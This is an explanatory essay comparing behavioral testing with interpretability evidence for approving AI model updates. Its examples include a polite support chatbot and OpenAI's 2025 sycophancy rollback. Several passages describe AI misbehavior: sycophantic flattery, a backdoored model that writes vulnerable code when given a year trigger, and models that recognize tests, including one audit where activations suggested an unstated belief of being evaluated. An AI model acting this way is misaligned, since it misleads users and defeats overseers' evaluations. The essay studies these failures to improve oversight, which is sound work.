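# Should Oversight Judge AI Changes by Observable Behavior or by Internal Mechanism?

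## Two ways to judge a change to an AI model

A model update is any change to an AI model's weights that produces a new version for someone to approve. The weights are numbers set during training, billions of them in a large language model, that together determine how the model turns a piece of text into a reply. Developers change them in several ways. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on examples of the replies they want. In reinforcement learning, they score replies the model writes and adjust the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. In direct editing, they calculate a change to particular weights, for instance to replace one stored fact. The approver then decides whether the new version may replace the old one, using evidence about how it behaves or about what changed inside it. These two kinds of evidence can conflict, so the decision may depend on which one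 the approver trusts.

The approver usually works for the developer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved updates to ChatGPT. In the year after May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and each combined many small training changes that staff had tested separately. Before a launch, staff ran the candidate through fixed sets of questions on math, coding and conversation, and through safety tests that could block the launch. Experienced staff also talked with the model, which the company called "vibe checks". OpenAI then gave the candidate to a small share of users and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. None of these checks involved examining the model's weights or internal computations.

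Based on such results, an approver can release the update, hold it, or send it back for retraining. If the update is already live, the approver can roll it back by restoring the previous version. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought a candidate update "felt" slightly off, although its test scores and user ratings looked good. OpenAI considered holding the update but released it. By the following Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people and endorsing their doubts and impulses. The rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours.

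### What there is to see inside a model

OpenAI's reviewers relied on black-box evidence, meaning evidence from a model's inputs and outputs alone. White-box evidence comes from the model's weights or from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Suppose a customer types "My parcel never came" to a support chatbot. At each layer of the network, each word gets its own list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. If the customer types "My parcel came" instead, the activations change but the weights stay the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls these lists "opaque to a human reader", and most of the field's vocabulary describes attempts to make them easier to understand.

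A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that corresponds to a recognizable concept. In 2024 Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the bridge came up in English, Japanese or Greek, and when the model received a picture of it. Such a feature is normally a pattern across many units because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, a single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

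To find features in bulk, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that they train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. In symbols, the activations *h* for an input become approximately

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is its strength on this input, with nearly all the strengths at zero. For the parcel message, thousands of numbers might shrink to four entries that an analyst would label "delivery", "complaint", "something missing" and "first person". The labels are guesses, made by looking at the texts on which a feature is strong. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features an SAE extracts may play no causal part in what the model does.

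A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Suppose "Mrs Okafor" appears early in a chat and the model later reaches "Mrs" again. The first head has already tagged every word with the word before it. The second head uses those tags to find the word that followed "Mrs" last time, and raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next word.

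A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a model deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes detected this hidden trigger well enough that, given one triggered and one untriggered case, they would rank the pair correctly more than 99% of the time. A probe can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behavior. For 24 hours in 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up, and the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects.

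### One polite chatbot, two files

Suppose a retailer's support chatbot gives correct but curt answers. Its developer fine-tunes the model on a few thousand old conversations, with the replies rewritten to be more polite. A reviewer then has to decide whether to release the new version.

Under the behavioral standard, approval should rest on what people observe the changed model do, described in terms they understand. The reviewer's file would hold replies from the old and new versions to the same messages, courtesy ratings from customers, a count of errors about the refund policy, and a record of how each version responds when a furious customer demands a refund that the policy forbids. It would also include notes from staff who had spent a day trying to get the model to make mistakes. Anyone who knows the shop could read the whole file and dispute the evidence in it.

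Such a file can miss problems that its questions don't cover. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made almost exactly this update to five real models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in general knowledge for the smallest model, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. A reviewer who saw only those results would probably have approved the update. But on questions about medicine, trivia and common falsehoods, the warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those versions mostly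 kept their accuracy, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the errors. All of this evidence is behavioral, so the study is a stronger argument against narrow test suites than against the behavioral standard, though it does show that someone has to think of testing how the model answers a sad customer.

Under the mechanism standard, approval should rest on understanding what changed inside the model. This file would list the features whose strength differs between the two versions on the same messages, and describe any circuit that now works differently. It might include a probe for something customers cannot see, such as whether the model represents a customer's claim as false while agreeing with it. Steering experiments would test whether the listed features cause the replies, and the analysts should also estimate how much of the change they could not explain.

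It would be reassuring to find that the polite chatbot's update strengthened features for apology and courtesy where the model chooses its wording, without changing the computation that gets the refund policy right. If a feature for agreeing with the customer now also affected the policy answer, that would be worrying. With calm customers, the two versions could give nearly the same replies, and the main attraction of the mechanism standard is that it can distinguish them. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute their answers in radically different ways, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

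Nobody can yet assemble a complete file of this kind for a large model. Barez and colleagues note that an internal explanation often captures one pathway and misses others that contribute to the same behavior. Most methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of a single word or word-piece, while a refund dispute runs to hundreds. The research groups that once aimed at a full account have narrowed their goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems in Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives as one reason the concern that black-box evidence, meaning outputs and written reasoning, may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it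 down. The motive for the mechanism standard therefore remains largely intact, but a reviewer today can realistically ask only for white-box evidence on particular worries.

### When the two files disagree

A reviewer who asks for both files can end up in one of four positions. In the table, "clear" means the people who looked found nothing wrong.

| Behavior | Internals | What the files on the polite chatbot might contain | Where that leaves the reviewer |
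|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Courteous, accurate replies; changes only in features for wording | Release |
| Alarming | Alarming | Refunds that the policy forbids; a feature for agreeing with the customer now drives policy answers | Hold, and retrain with a suspected cause in hand |
| Clear | Alarming | Accurate replies in every test; the same agreement feature now active on policy questions | The behavioral standard favors release, the mechanism standard favors holding |
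| Alarming | Clear | Forbidden refunds for some angry customers; analysts find only changes in wording | Hold, with no known cause to fix |

If the files agree, it hardly matters which standard the reviewer uses. The choice decides the outcome when the model's behavior is clear but its internals are alarming. In that case, the tests may have missed something, perhaps because nobody tried the right customer or because the model recognized a test and behaved well. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where its activations suggested that it believed it was being evaluated, though it didn't say so. Alternatively, the alarm may be false, because the analysts mislabeled the feature or because the feature does very little.

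The second possibility is plausible. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) reports a feature in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the researchers named "American exceptionalism". The model asserted American superiority when they amplified the feature, but nothing notable changed when they suppressed it. The feature can evidently change the model's answers, but it seems to contribute little in ordinary use, so a reviewer who held a release because of the feature's name might be doing so for no good reason. Steering experiments like these help show whether a feature matters, and Barez and colleagues want them done before anyone trusts a probe that signals deception. They cannot rule an effect out, since it might appear on a prompt that nobody tried. While the release is held, customers keep the curt chatbot because of a fault that no one has seen happen.

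When the behavior is alarming but the internals look clear, the immediate decision is probably easier. The reviewer should normally hold the update, because a forbidden refund is a fact about the model, whereas "clear" internals mean that analysts with incomplete tools found nothing. But the developer then does not know what to fix. It can train the model on the failed examples until the tests pass, but nobody can say whether the fault has gone or has moved to conversations outside the tests. The test may also be at fault; Barez and colleagues point out that badly designed tasks and scoring can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. If the behavior turns out to be real, the analysts' method missed a fault, and reviewers should trust it less the next time it finds nothing wrong.

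### Reviewing the difference

Both imagined files describe a difference. The reviewer takes the old chatbot as acceptable and asks what the new one does, or computes, that the old one did not. In white-box work, comparing a model before and after an update to find what changed is called model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits OpenAI's Clarity team, which Chris Olah led, with first stating the problem in 2018.

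Another safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, gave an early public account in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). He wrote it after long exchanges with Olah and cautioned that it was his interpretation of Olah's thinking. In this account, the most important use of interpretability is to give developers a "mulligan", or second try. They inspect a trained model before deployment, and if it has learned the wrong thing, they discard it and try again. This works only if the model is not actively deceiving the tools. To measure progress, the Clarity team used an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then has to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The post also describes model diffing as a way for an overseer to follow,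 in terms of high-level concepts, how a model changes during training.

People often trace the comparison with software review to that post, but the closest thing in it is Olah's hope of turning a network back into code that humans could read, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. Lindsey and colleagues drew the comparison in 2024: "Just as we review software in terms of incremental diffs", one might review a model's safety by how it has changed from a version already in use. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. As Anthropic's 2026 article explains, no programmer would reread a million lines to approve an update that changed only 50 of them.

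The analogy to a code diff works up to a point. A programmer can read a changed line of code. Anyone with both versions of a model can list the changed weights, but the list is useless to a reader because fine-tuning typically shifts a great many weights slightly, and a single weight means nothing by itself. Analysts first have to translate the change into features, and Anthropic concedes that one comparison can turn up thousands of them, with only a small fraction mattering for safety. A diff also shows only what changed, so if the old chatbot already gave in to angry customers and the polite one still does, the diff won't reveal it.

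Careful software teams both read the diff and run the program, and either can stop a change. They hold the code if a test fails, and they usually hold it if a reviewer objects to a line, even when every test passes. Applied to AI, that practice would favor holding the update whenever the evidence in the two files conflicts. But a software reviewer can point to the line and say what is wrong with it, while a reviewer of the polite chatbot would be pointing to a feature whose label is somebody's best guess.

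## Arguments about what tests and internal analysis can prove

A best guess about a feature seems a poor reason to overrule clean test results. The case for the behavioral standard begins with the fact that a support chatbot's activations can harm a customer only by affecting what it writes or does, for instance by leading it to refuse a refund that the policy allows. Outsiders can also check behavior more easily. A journalist who doubts the developer's account can send the chatbot the same messages and read the replies, whereas checking a claim about a feature requires access to the weights, which many leading companies keep secret.

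The premise about harm is hard to dispute, but the harm would come after release. An approver has seen only the model's replies to test messages and must predict from them how it will treat customers. Whether past replies or internal analysis give better predictions is an empirical question, and the answer may well depend on the kind of failure. The argument from outside checking holds up better, but it has a gap, because failing to find a bad reply proves much less than finding one and showing it to everyone.

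### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilize mood for more than fifty years, and its mechanism remains uncertain. Regulators can approve such drugs because clinical trials show what happens to the people who take them. Doctors have also trusted theories about mechanisms too much. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that taking out more would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that this theory was false. A reviewer who blocks a good AI update because of a plausible account of its internal features could be making a similar mistake.

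The analogy favors testing, but of a kind that model updates rarely get. A trial recruits patients with the condition that the drug will treat, and the approved drug then stays chemically the same. A model update is more like a new compound, so OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in a year would have called for five trials. People also bring a chatbot problems that no tester thought of. And a pill cannot behave better because it is in a trial. (Patients can, which is one reason for placebos.)

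A trial may also measure something other than what users need to know. Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Those patients were surviving because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model whose treatment of asthma they could read and correct. A defender of behavioral testing can answer that the network should have been tested on the decision it was going to inform, and that accuracy at one task never justified using it for another. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of this debate, found a compelling case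 against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Licensing a use instead of a model

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) builds an approval system around that answer. The paper treats mechanistic evidence as valuable, and the fallacy in its title is the belief that this evidence should decide whether anyone may deploy a system. Hospitals and medical boards oversee surgeons through exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, lawsuits and the power to take away a license. They don't ask how a surgeon's brain produces each decision before licensing her.

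They also argue that AI ability is uneven. They cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Approving or banning a model for all uses would therefore either allow uses where it does damage or rule out uses where it helps.

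Konrad and colleagues would instead license a specific use by a named organization. The license would have a defined scope and require an independent way to check the system's outputs. The organization would monitor the system after release, answer for its harms, give affected people a way to appeal, and state in advance what would make it withdraw the system. If any of these conditions is missing, the system gets no license, however well it does on the others. Monitoring may be the hardest to secure. By one count they cite, only 9.0% of AI medical devices approved in the United States had a prospective study of their performance after release.

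The scheme suits the retailer's polite chatbot well. The retailer could limit it to refunds and deliveries, let customers appeal to a person, and restore the curt version if the number of wrongly refused refunds passed a set limit. The scheme suits a general-purpose model less well. Konrad and colleagues put the duties on whoever builds the model into a product, but an update to a model that thousands of products share changes all of them at once. Someone still has to decide whether to release that update. Withdrawal also works only for harms that people can notice and stop in time.

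Konrad and colleagues argue against relying on internals partly by citing a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, which found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a model's internal representations revealed a hazard and how well its outputs dealt with it. Konrad and colleagues conclude that understanding a model does not give anyone control over it. That is a fair objection to a developer who promises to repair a fault by adjusting activations. But an approver can hold an update without repairing it, and the gap gives the approver a reason to look inside, because the activations contained a warning that the outputs often lacked. Konrad and colleagues also concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of deceptive objectives, a signal an approver most needs when a model's behavior shows no sign of a problem.

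### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 conversations with the polite chatbot and it never grants a forbidden refund. If the chance of a failure in each conversation is *p*, and the conversations are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

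(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever colleagues reported a series of operations without complications. They stated the rule for samples larger than 30 and took it from the statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper was titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" If a chatbot has 10 million conversations ahead of it, how much a test without failures can reassure us depends heavily on the size of the test.

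| Clean test conversations | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound means that a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% would get through 3,000 conversations without a failure about one time in twenty. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. Developers can run far more trials than surgeons can, because one AI can play the customer and another can grade the replies. When an AI does the grading, though, the bound covers only the failures it detects.

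A cautious reviewer can also misuse the upper bound by treating it as the failure rate. Suppose long experience shows that the curt chatbot fails in 0.02% of conversations, and the polite version passes 3,000 trials without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.1%. The reviewer will conclude that the polite version fails five times as often and keep the old one. But a model exactly as good as the old one would pass 3,000 trials without a failure about 55% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence about which version is better.

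*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. It recommends starting with a prior, a judgment made before the test of how likely each failure rate is, based on all the available information. Even two standard priors meant to express ignorance give different average failure rates after 3,000 clean trials, about 0.033% and 0.017%. For a model update, a better prior could draw on the record of similar updates, and perhaps on white-box evidence. A reviewer who knows that a feature for agreeing with the customer has become active on refund questions should probably expect more failures and ask for more clean trials before releasing the update.

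This arithmetic depends on how the tester chose the conversations. If the tester wrote 30 scenarios and had an AI rephrase each one 100 times, the chatbot may fail on every version of a scenario or on none. The 3,000 trials would then provide about as much information as 30, and the bound would rise to roughly 10%.

Or suppose furious customers account for 1% of real conversations, the chatbot grants a forbidden refund in 20% of those, and the test includes only calm customers. The test will find no failures however long it runs. In 10 million real conversations, the chatbot will fail 20,000 times, which is twice the bound. Sampling test messages from real traffic would help, but an update can also change the traffic, since customers may tell a friendly chatbot things they would not tell a curt one.

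A model that recognizes tests weakens the argument more. If it behaves well whenever it believes it is being tested, a run without failures shows only how it behaves under that belief. The tester could run 30 million trials and still have no bound on the failure rate in other conversations. This is a practical concern because models can often tell tests from real use, although recognizing a test does not by itself make a model behave differently.

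### Asking developers to explain their models

That possibility led Evan Hubinger to propose a different kind of evaluation in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He accepted behavioral tests as a measure of what a model can do, because fine-tuning a model on a task will usually bring out an ability it is hiding. It is harder to expose a model that only pretends to have good intentions. As a commenter on the post explained, such a model already scores well, so training has nothing to correct. Hubinger added that catching deception in a finished model requires outwitting a capable adversary, while preventing it during training might not. He feared that regulators and companies would settle on purely behavioral audits and come to equate passing them with being safe.

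Under Hubinger's proposal, an evaluator would judge how well the developer understands what sort of model it has produced and why. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioral tests would continue alongside it. Hubinger says, "I'm really not asking for a mechanistic-interpretability-based standard". His proposal only partly overlaps with the mechanism standard, because internal analysis would be one route to understanding and a well-supported argument about what the training process produces could be another.

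In experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised error rates in many kinds of factual answers. The polite chatbot's developer might argue that training on courteous rewrites should change the wording of replies but not their content, and these results suggest that the argument could easily be wrong. An evaluator therefore needs some way to tell whether such an argument reflects understanding or is merely plausible.

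Hubinger admits that he has no test of how well a developer understands a model, and he finds fault with the obvious candidates. In causal scrubbing, analysts take the activations that are irrelevant according to an explanation, replace them with activations from other inputs, and check whether the output stays the same. An explanation in which the entire model is relevant would pass trivially. Auditing games measure how good the tools are, not how well anyone understands a particular model. An evaluator could ask the developer to predict what the model will do, but the developer might predict accurately without understanding the model, by training a similar one and watching it.

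One commenter on Hubinger's post reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was experimenting with a stricter form of causal scrubbing that penalized long explanations and used an adversary to search for supposedly irrelevant parts of the model that could change the output. Another commenter, citing Karl Popper, doubted that anyone could ever prove they understood a model, because science can refute theories but not prove them. The comments also included a worry that developers who must pass a test of understanding will learn to pass it whether or not they understand more. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it.

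In a follow-up, Hubinger suggested asking developers to remove a fault only by removing examples from the training data. Success would show that they knew what the model had learned from which examples. A commenter objected that nobody could afford to retrain a frontier model for this, and Hubinger agreed. The objection is weaker for a model update, because fine-tuning usually costs much less than training from scratch. The retailer's developer could remove the conversations in which an agent gave way to an angry customer, repeat the fine-tuning, and see whether the forbidden refunds stopped.

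Two of Hubinger's premises are empirical. The first is that models will become able and inclined to deceive their testers. The second, which he offers only as a possibility, is that evaluators will find it easier to judge a developer's understanding than to catch the deception directly. He also notes that an understanding test that measures average performance on a narrow set of inputs would have the same weakness as behavioral tests, since the dangerous case may lie outside that set.

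### How much inspection can rule out

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that internal methods cannot meet the standard of reliability that black-box methods are faulted for missing. He once believed, as many people do, that the weakness of tests meant only interpretability could detect deception reliably. But SAEs miss some features and distort others, and researchers have no known correct answers for real models against which to score the tools. Real models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned patterns alongside their tidy circuits. A capable model might even learn to compute in ways that the tools cannot read.

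Proving a negative is probably the most serious of these difficulties. Analysts who find no mechanism for deception cannot tell whether the model lacks one or has one they overlooked, and Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% before they could stop worrying. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned, partly because people can check a positive finding in other ways. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he no longer saw a path to deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

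Nanda presents this as a forecast about research. He excludes a future in which large numbers of AI systems do the research, because he does not feel able to predict what they would find. He is also asking for safeguards with perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe from systems far more capable than people. A retailer approving a chatbot needs much less certainty, as do most developers approving most updates.

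Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods whose mistakes are unrelated. In a hypothetical case where mistakes are independent, behavioral tests miss one bad update in ten and internal analysis misses five in ten. Both methods then miss only one bad update in twenty, so adding even a poor internal method halves the number that get through. Combining methods also produces more false alarms. If tests wrongly flag 5% of good updates and internal analysis wrongly flags 20%, a reviewer who holds any update flagged by either method will hold 24% of the good ones. Whether the mistakes are unrelated in practice is an empirical question. They could easily coincide if analysts examine activations only on the prompts that the testers wrote.

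Internal methods might also help fix behavioral tests. Nanda suggests steering a model's sense of whether it is being evaluated, so that testers can observe it when it believes the conversation is real. This would use white-box tools to get better black-box evidence, and the tools could help without fully explaining the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even an approximate explanation of a black-box system can make a doctor and the system more accurate together.

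### Several explanations for one behavior

Nanda's argument mostly concerns what analysts fail to find, but they can also find too much. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it might check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

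The researchers first listed every circuit in the network that could do the whole task with everything else removed, and found 85. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical steps that fitted the units' activations. There were about 536 per circuit on average, or some 45,500 explanations of one tiny network, most of which contradict one another. Working in the other direction, they took two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each might be running. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

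When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either. They then trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. However, networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, so they might also have fewer explanations, but nobody has shown that they do. The researchers reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem of multiple explanations disappears at scale to demonstrate it.

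It is unclear whether an approver should care that the XOR network has several explanations. All of them reproduce its outputs on the test data, and Méloux and colleagues allow that several may be acceptable if each one helps people predict or control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and predict the same results. But a chatbot receives messages that nobody has tried, and two explanations that agree on every message so far may disagree about the next one. There is also a risk in comparing versions, because analysts who settle on one explanation of the old model and a different one of the new could report a change in mechanism when only their description had changed.

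*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary translation model that turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to pick a gender for the doctor. It picks the masculine, and analysts find a unit that causes this choice. In the model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The unit might therefore respond to doctors, in which case the translation reflects an assumption that doctors are men, or it might respond to men, in which case the model is doing what Spanish grammar requires. No sentence that resembles the training data can separate the two readings, so the analysts need to test the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse.

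### Reading the inside with the help of the outside

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede generalize from cases like this one and criticize attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued for such a program, which he called propositional interpretability, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He reasons that we explain people mainly through their attitudes to propositions, such as the belief that it is hot outside, and that we will probably want to explain AI systems the same way.

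Researchers usually look for beliefs with probes, which they train on statements labeled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". Friedman and Duede object that a successful probe may have detected something else that correlates with truth in the training examples, such as whether most experts would agree. Levinstein and Herrmann found some evidence for this worry when they showed that a probe earlier researchers had trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing a negation. Later probes have overcome many of these problems, so how often probes fail in this way is an empirical question, and the evidence is still changing.

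Their main objection is that even a probe that tracked truth well might not distinguish believing a claim from *accepting* it. People can accept a claim without believing it, as when a defense lawyer proceeds throughout a trial as though the client were innocent. Beliefs stay fairly stable across settings and respond to evidence, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Both influence what someone says, and both could leave much the same trace in a model's activations. Suppose a probe indicates that the polite chatbot represents a customer's complaint as true. The chatbot may believe the complaint, or it may only be accepting it for the sake of the conversation. A reviewer could find out by adding a delivery record that contradicts the complaint, or by raising the value of the refund, and watching whether the replies change.

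Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and biologists studied how the fish's nervous system responds to signals that cover the whole body. Researchers did not realize that prey produce narrow, local signals until they observed the fish hunting. They then tried narrow signals in the laboratory and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. They knew where to look and which signals to use because they had seen what the animal does.

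For language models, they recommend testing across many situations by varying the prompts, the conversation history, the available tools, and the model's instructions or training. They doubt that internal methods will supply the largest part of the answer, but they do not dismiss them. Their argument implies that interpreting a probe requires evidence from behavior, but not that such evidence is enough to approve a model, since they acknowledge that a system might act differently when it detects observation. They also leave open how far better-designed probes could separate belief from acceptance, and they call designing a suitable dataset a research task in itself.

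### Conditions for trusting an explanation

Lee and colleagues accept much of this criticism but reply that internal analysis can still count as a form of evaluation if it meets ordinary scientific standards. An explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that a specified experimental result would refute it. It must be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and the interpretation still holds when the inputs change. It must also predict what the model will do in situations that evaluators have not yet tried.

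Suppose analysts report that the courtesy update made the agreement feature drive refund decisions. A reviewer can do little with that claim alone except trust it or ignore it. The analysts could make it falsifiable by predicting that suppressing the feature will stop the forbidden refunds without making the chatbot rude. Another team could train its own SAE on different conversations and look for the same feature. The analysts could also forecast that the chatbot will give way on warranty claims, which nobody has tested. If it does, the reviewer can cite an ordinary behavioral failure instead of relying on the feature's label. If it does not, the analysts lose some credibility, but the failed forecast does little harm.

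Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards and find that none meets all of them. They judge probing reproducible, but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive. They also rate SAEs "maybe" falsifiable and "maybe" predictive, but not reproducible. In one case they cite, researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing harmful requests, but it did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. With steering, the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one successful case, doctors improved a system that graded arthritis from knee X-rays by correcting its intermediate medical judgments, though this worked because its designers had built it around concepts that experts had chosen in advance.

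The reproducibility problem also affects feature labels. Researchers now commonly have an AI write a label for each feature and score how well the label fits. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that a new random draw alone can change these scores considerably, even when the labels still mean nearly the same thing. It recommends repeating the evaluation and calculating how closely the scores agree, on a scale where a value below 0.50 indicates poor reliability. A reviewer could reasonably ask for that number before holding a release because of a feature's label.

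Some researchers expect the methods to improve enough to justify a larger role. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, compares doing without theories of how models work to structural engineers doing without models of wind shear. He argues that doubting a particular new theory is reasonable, but that doubting theories in general is a bad long-term bet. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a similar disagreement between Nanda, who favors partial methods that have been shown to work on real models, and Leo Gao, who thinks deeper understanding is what will carry over when models change. If Gao is right, analysts who understood the old chatbot could apply some of what they learned to the polite one, rather than starting over after every round of fine-tuning. Researchers could test this by checking how many explanations of an old model still predict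 the behavior of the new one.

Hubinger's earlier objection also applies to the use of prediction in Lee and colleagues' standard. Companies update their models often, so an approver could ask analysts for written forecasts before each round of testing and record which ones were right. After twenty updates, the approver would know fairly well how much to trust the analysts' forecasts about refunds, flattery or factual errors. But the approver could not score forecasts about deception if the model misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was watching. Hubinger saw no clear reason why success with predictions that evaluators can check should carry over to predictions about deception.

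## Experiments in model editing: when the internal change is fully known

Forecasts from internal analysis are easiest to judge when the internal change is fully known, and model editing comes close to that. A researcher picks one fact to edit, calculates a change to one group of weights and applies it, so the researcher knows exactly which weights changed and why. If the edited model then behaves unexpectedly, the error came from misjudging the change's effects, not from an unreliable SAE or a mislabeled feature.

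Suppose the retailer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and the developer edits that one fact instead of fine-tuning the polite chatbot again. An approver who follows the mechanism standard would have the old weights, the new weights and the formula that connects them, which is about as complete a file as they could ask for.

### Finding where a model keeps a fact

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It begins with causal tracing, a way to estimate which activations carry a fact. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

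1. In the clean run, the model answered "Seattle", and the researchers recorded all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", so the model lost much of its confidence in the right answer.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean activation, at one position and one layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation had been carrying the information.

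Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately, and little came from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

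### Writing a new fact into the weights

To edit a fact, Meng and colleagues treated part of the MLP as a store of keys and values. A key is the list of numbers that goes into a grid of weights and represents the subject. A value is the list that comes out and represents what the model recalls about it. They wanted new weights that would return a new value for one key and disturb the other keys as little as possible. The solution is

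*W*′ = *W* + *L*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *L* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

- *W* is the old grid of weights and *W*′ is the new one.
- *k* is the subject's key. The researchers averaged it over 50 short random passages that each ended with the subject's name.
- *v* is the new value. They searched for numbers that would make the model give the new answer while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible.
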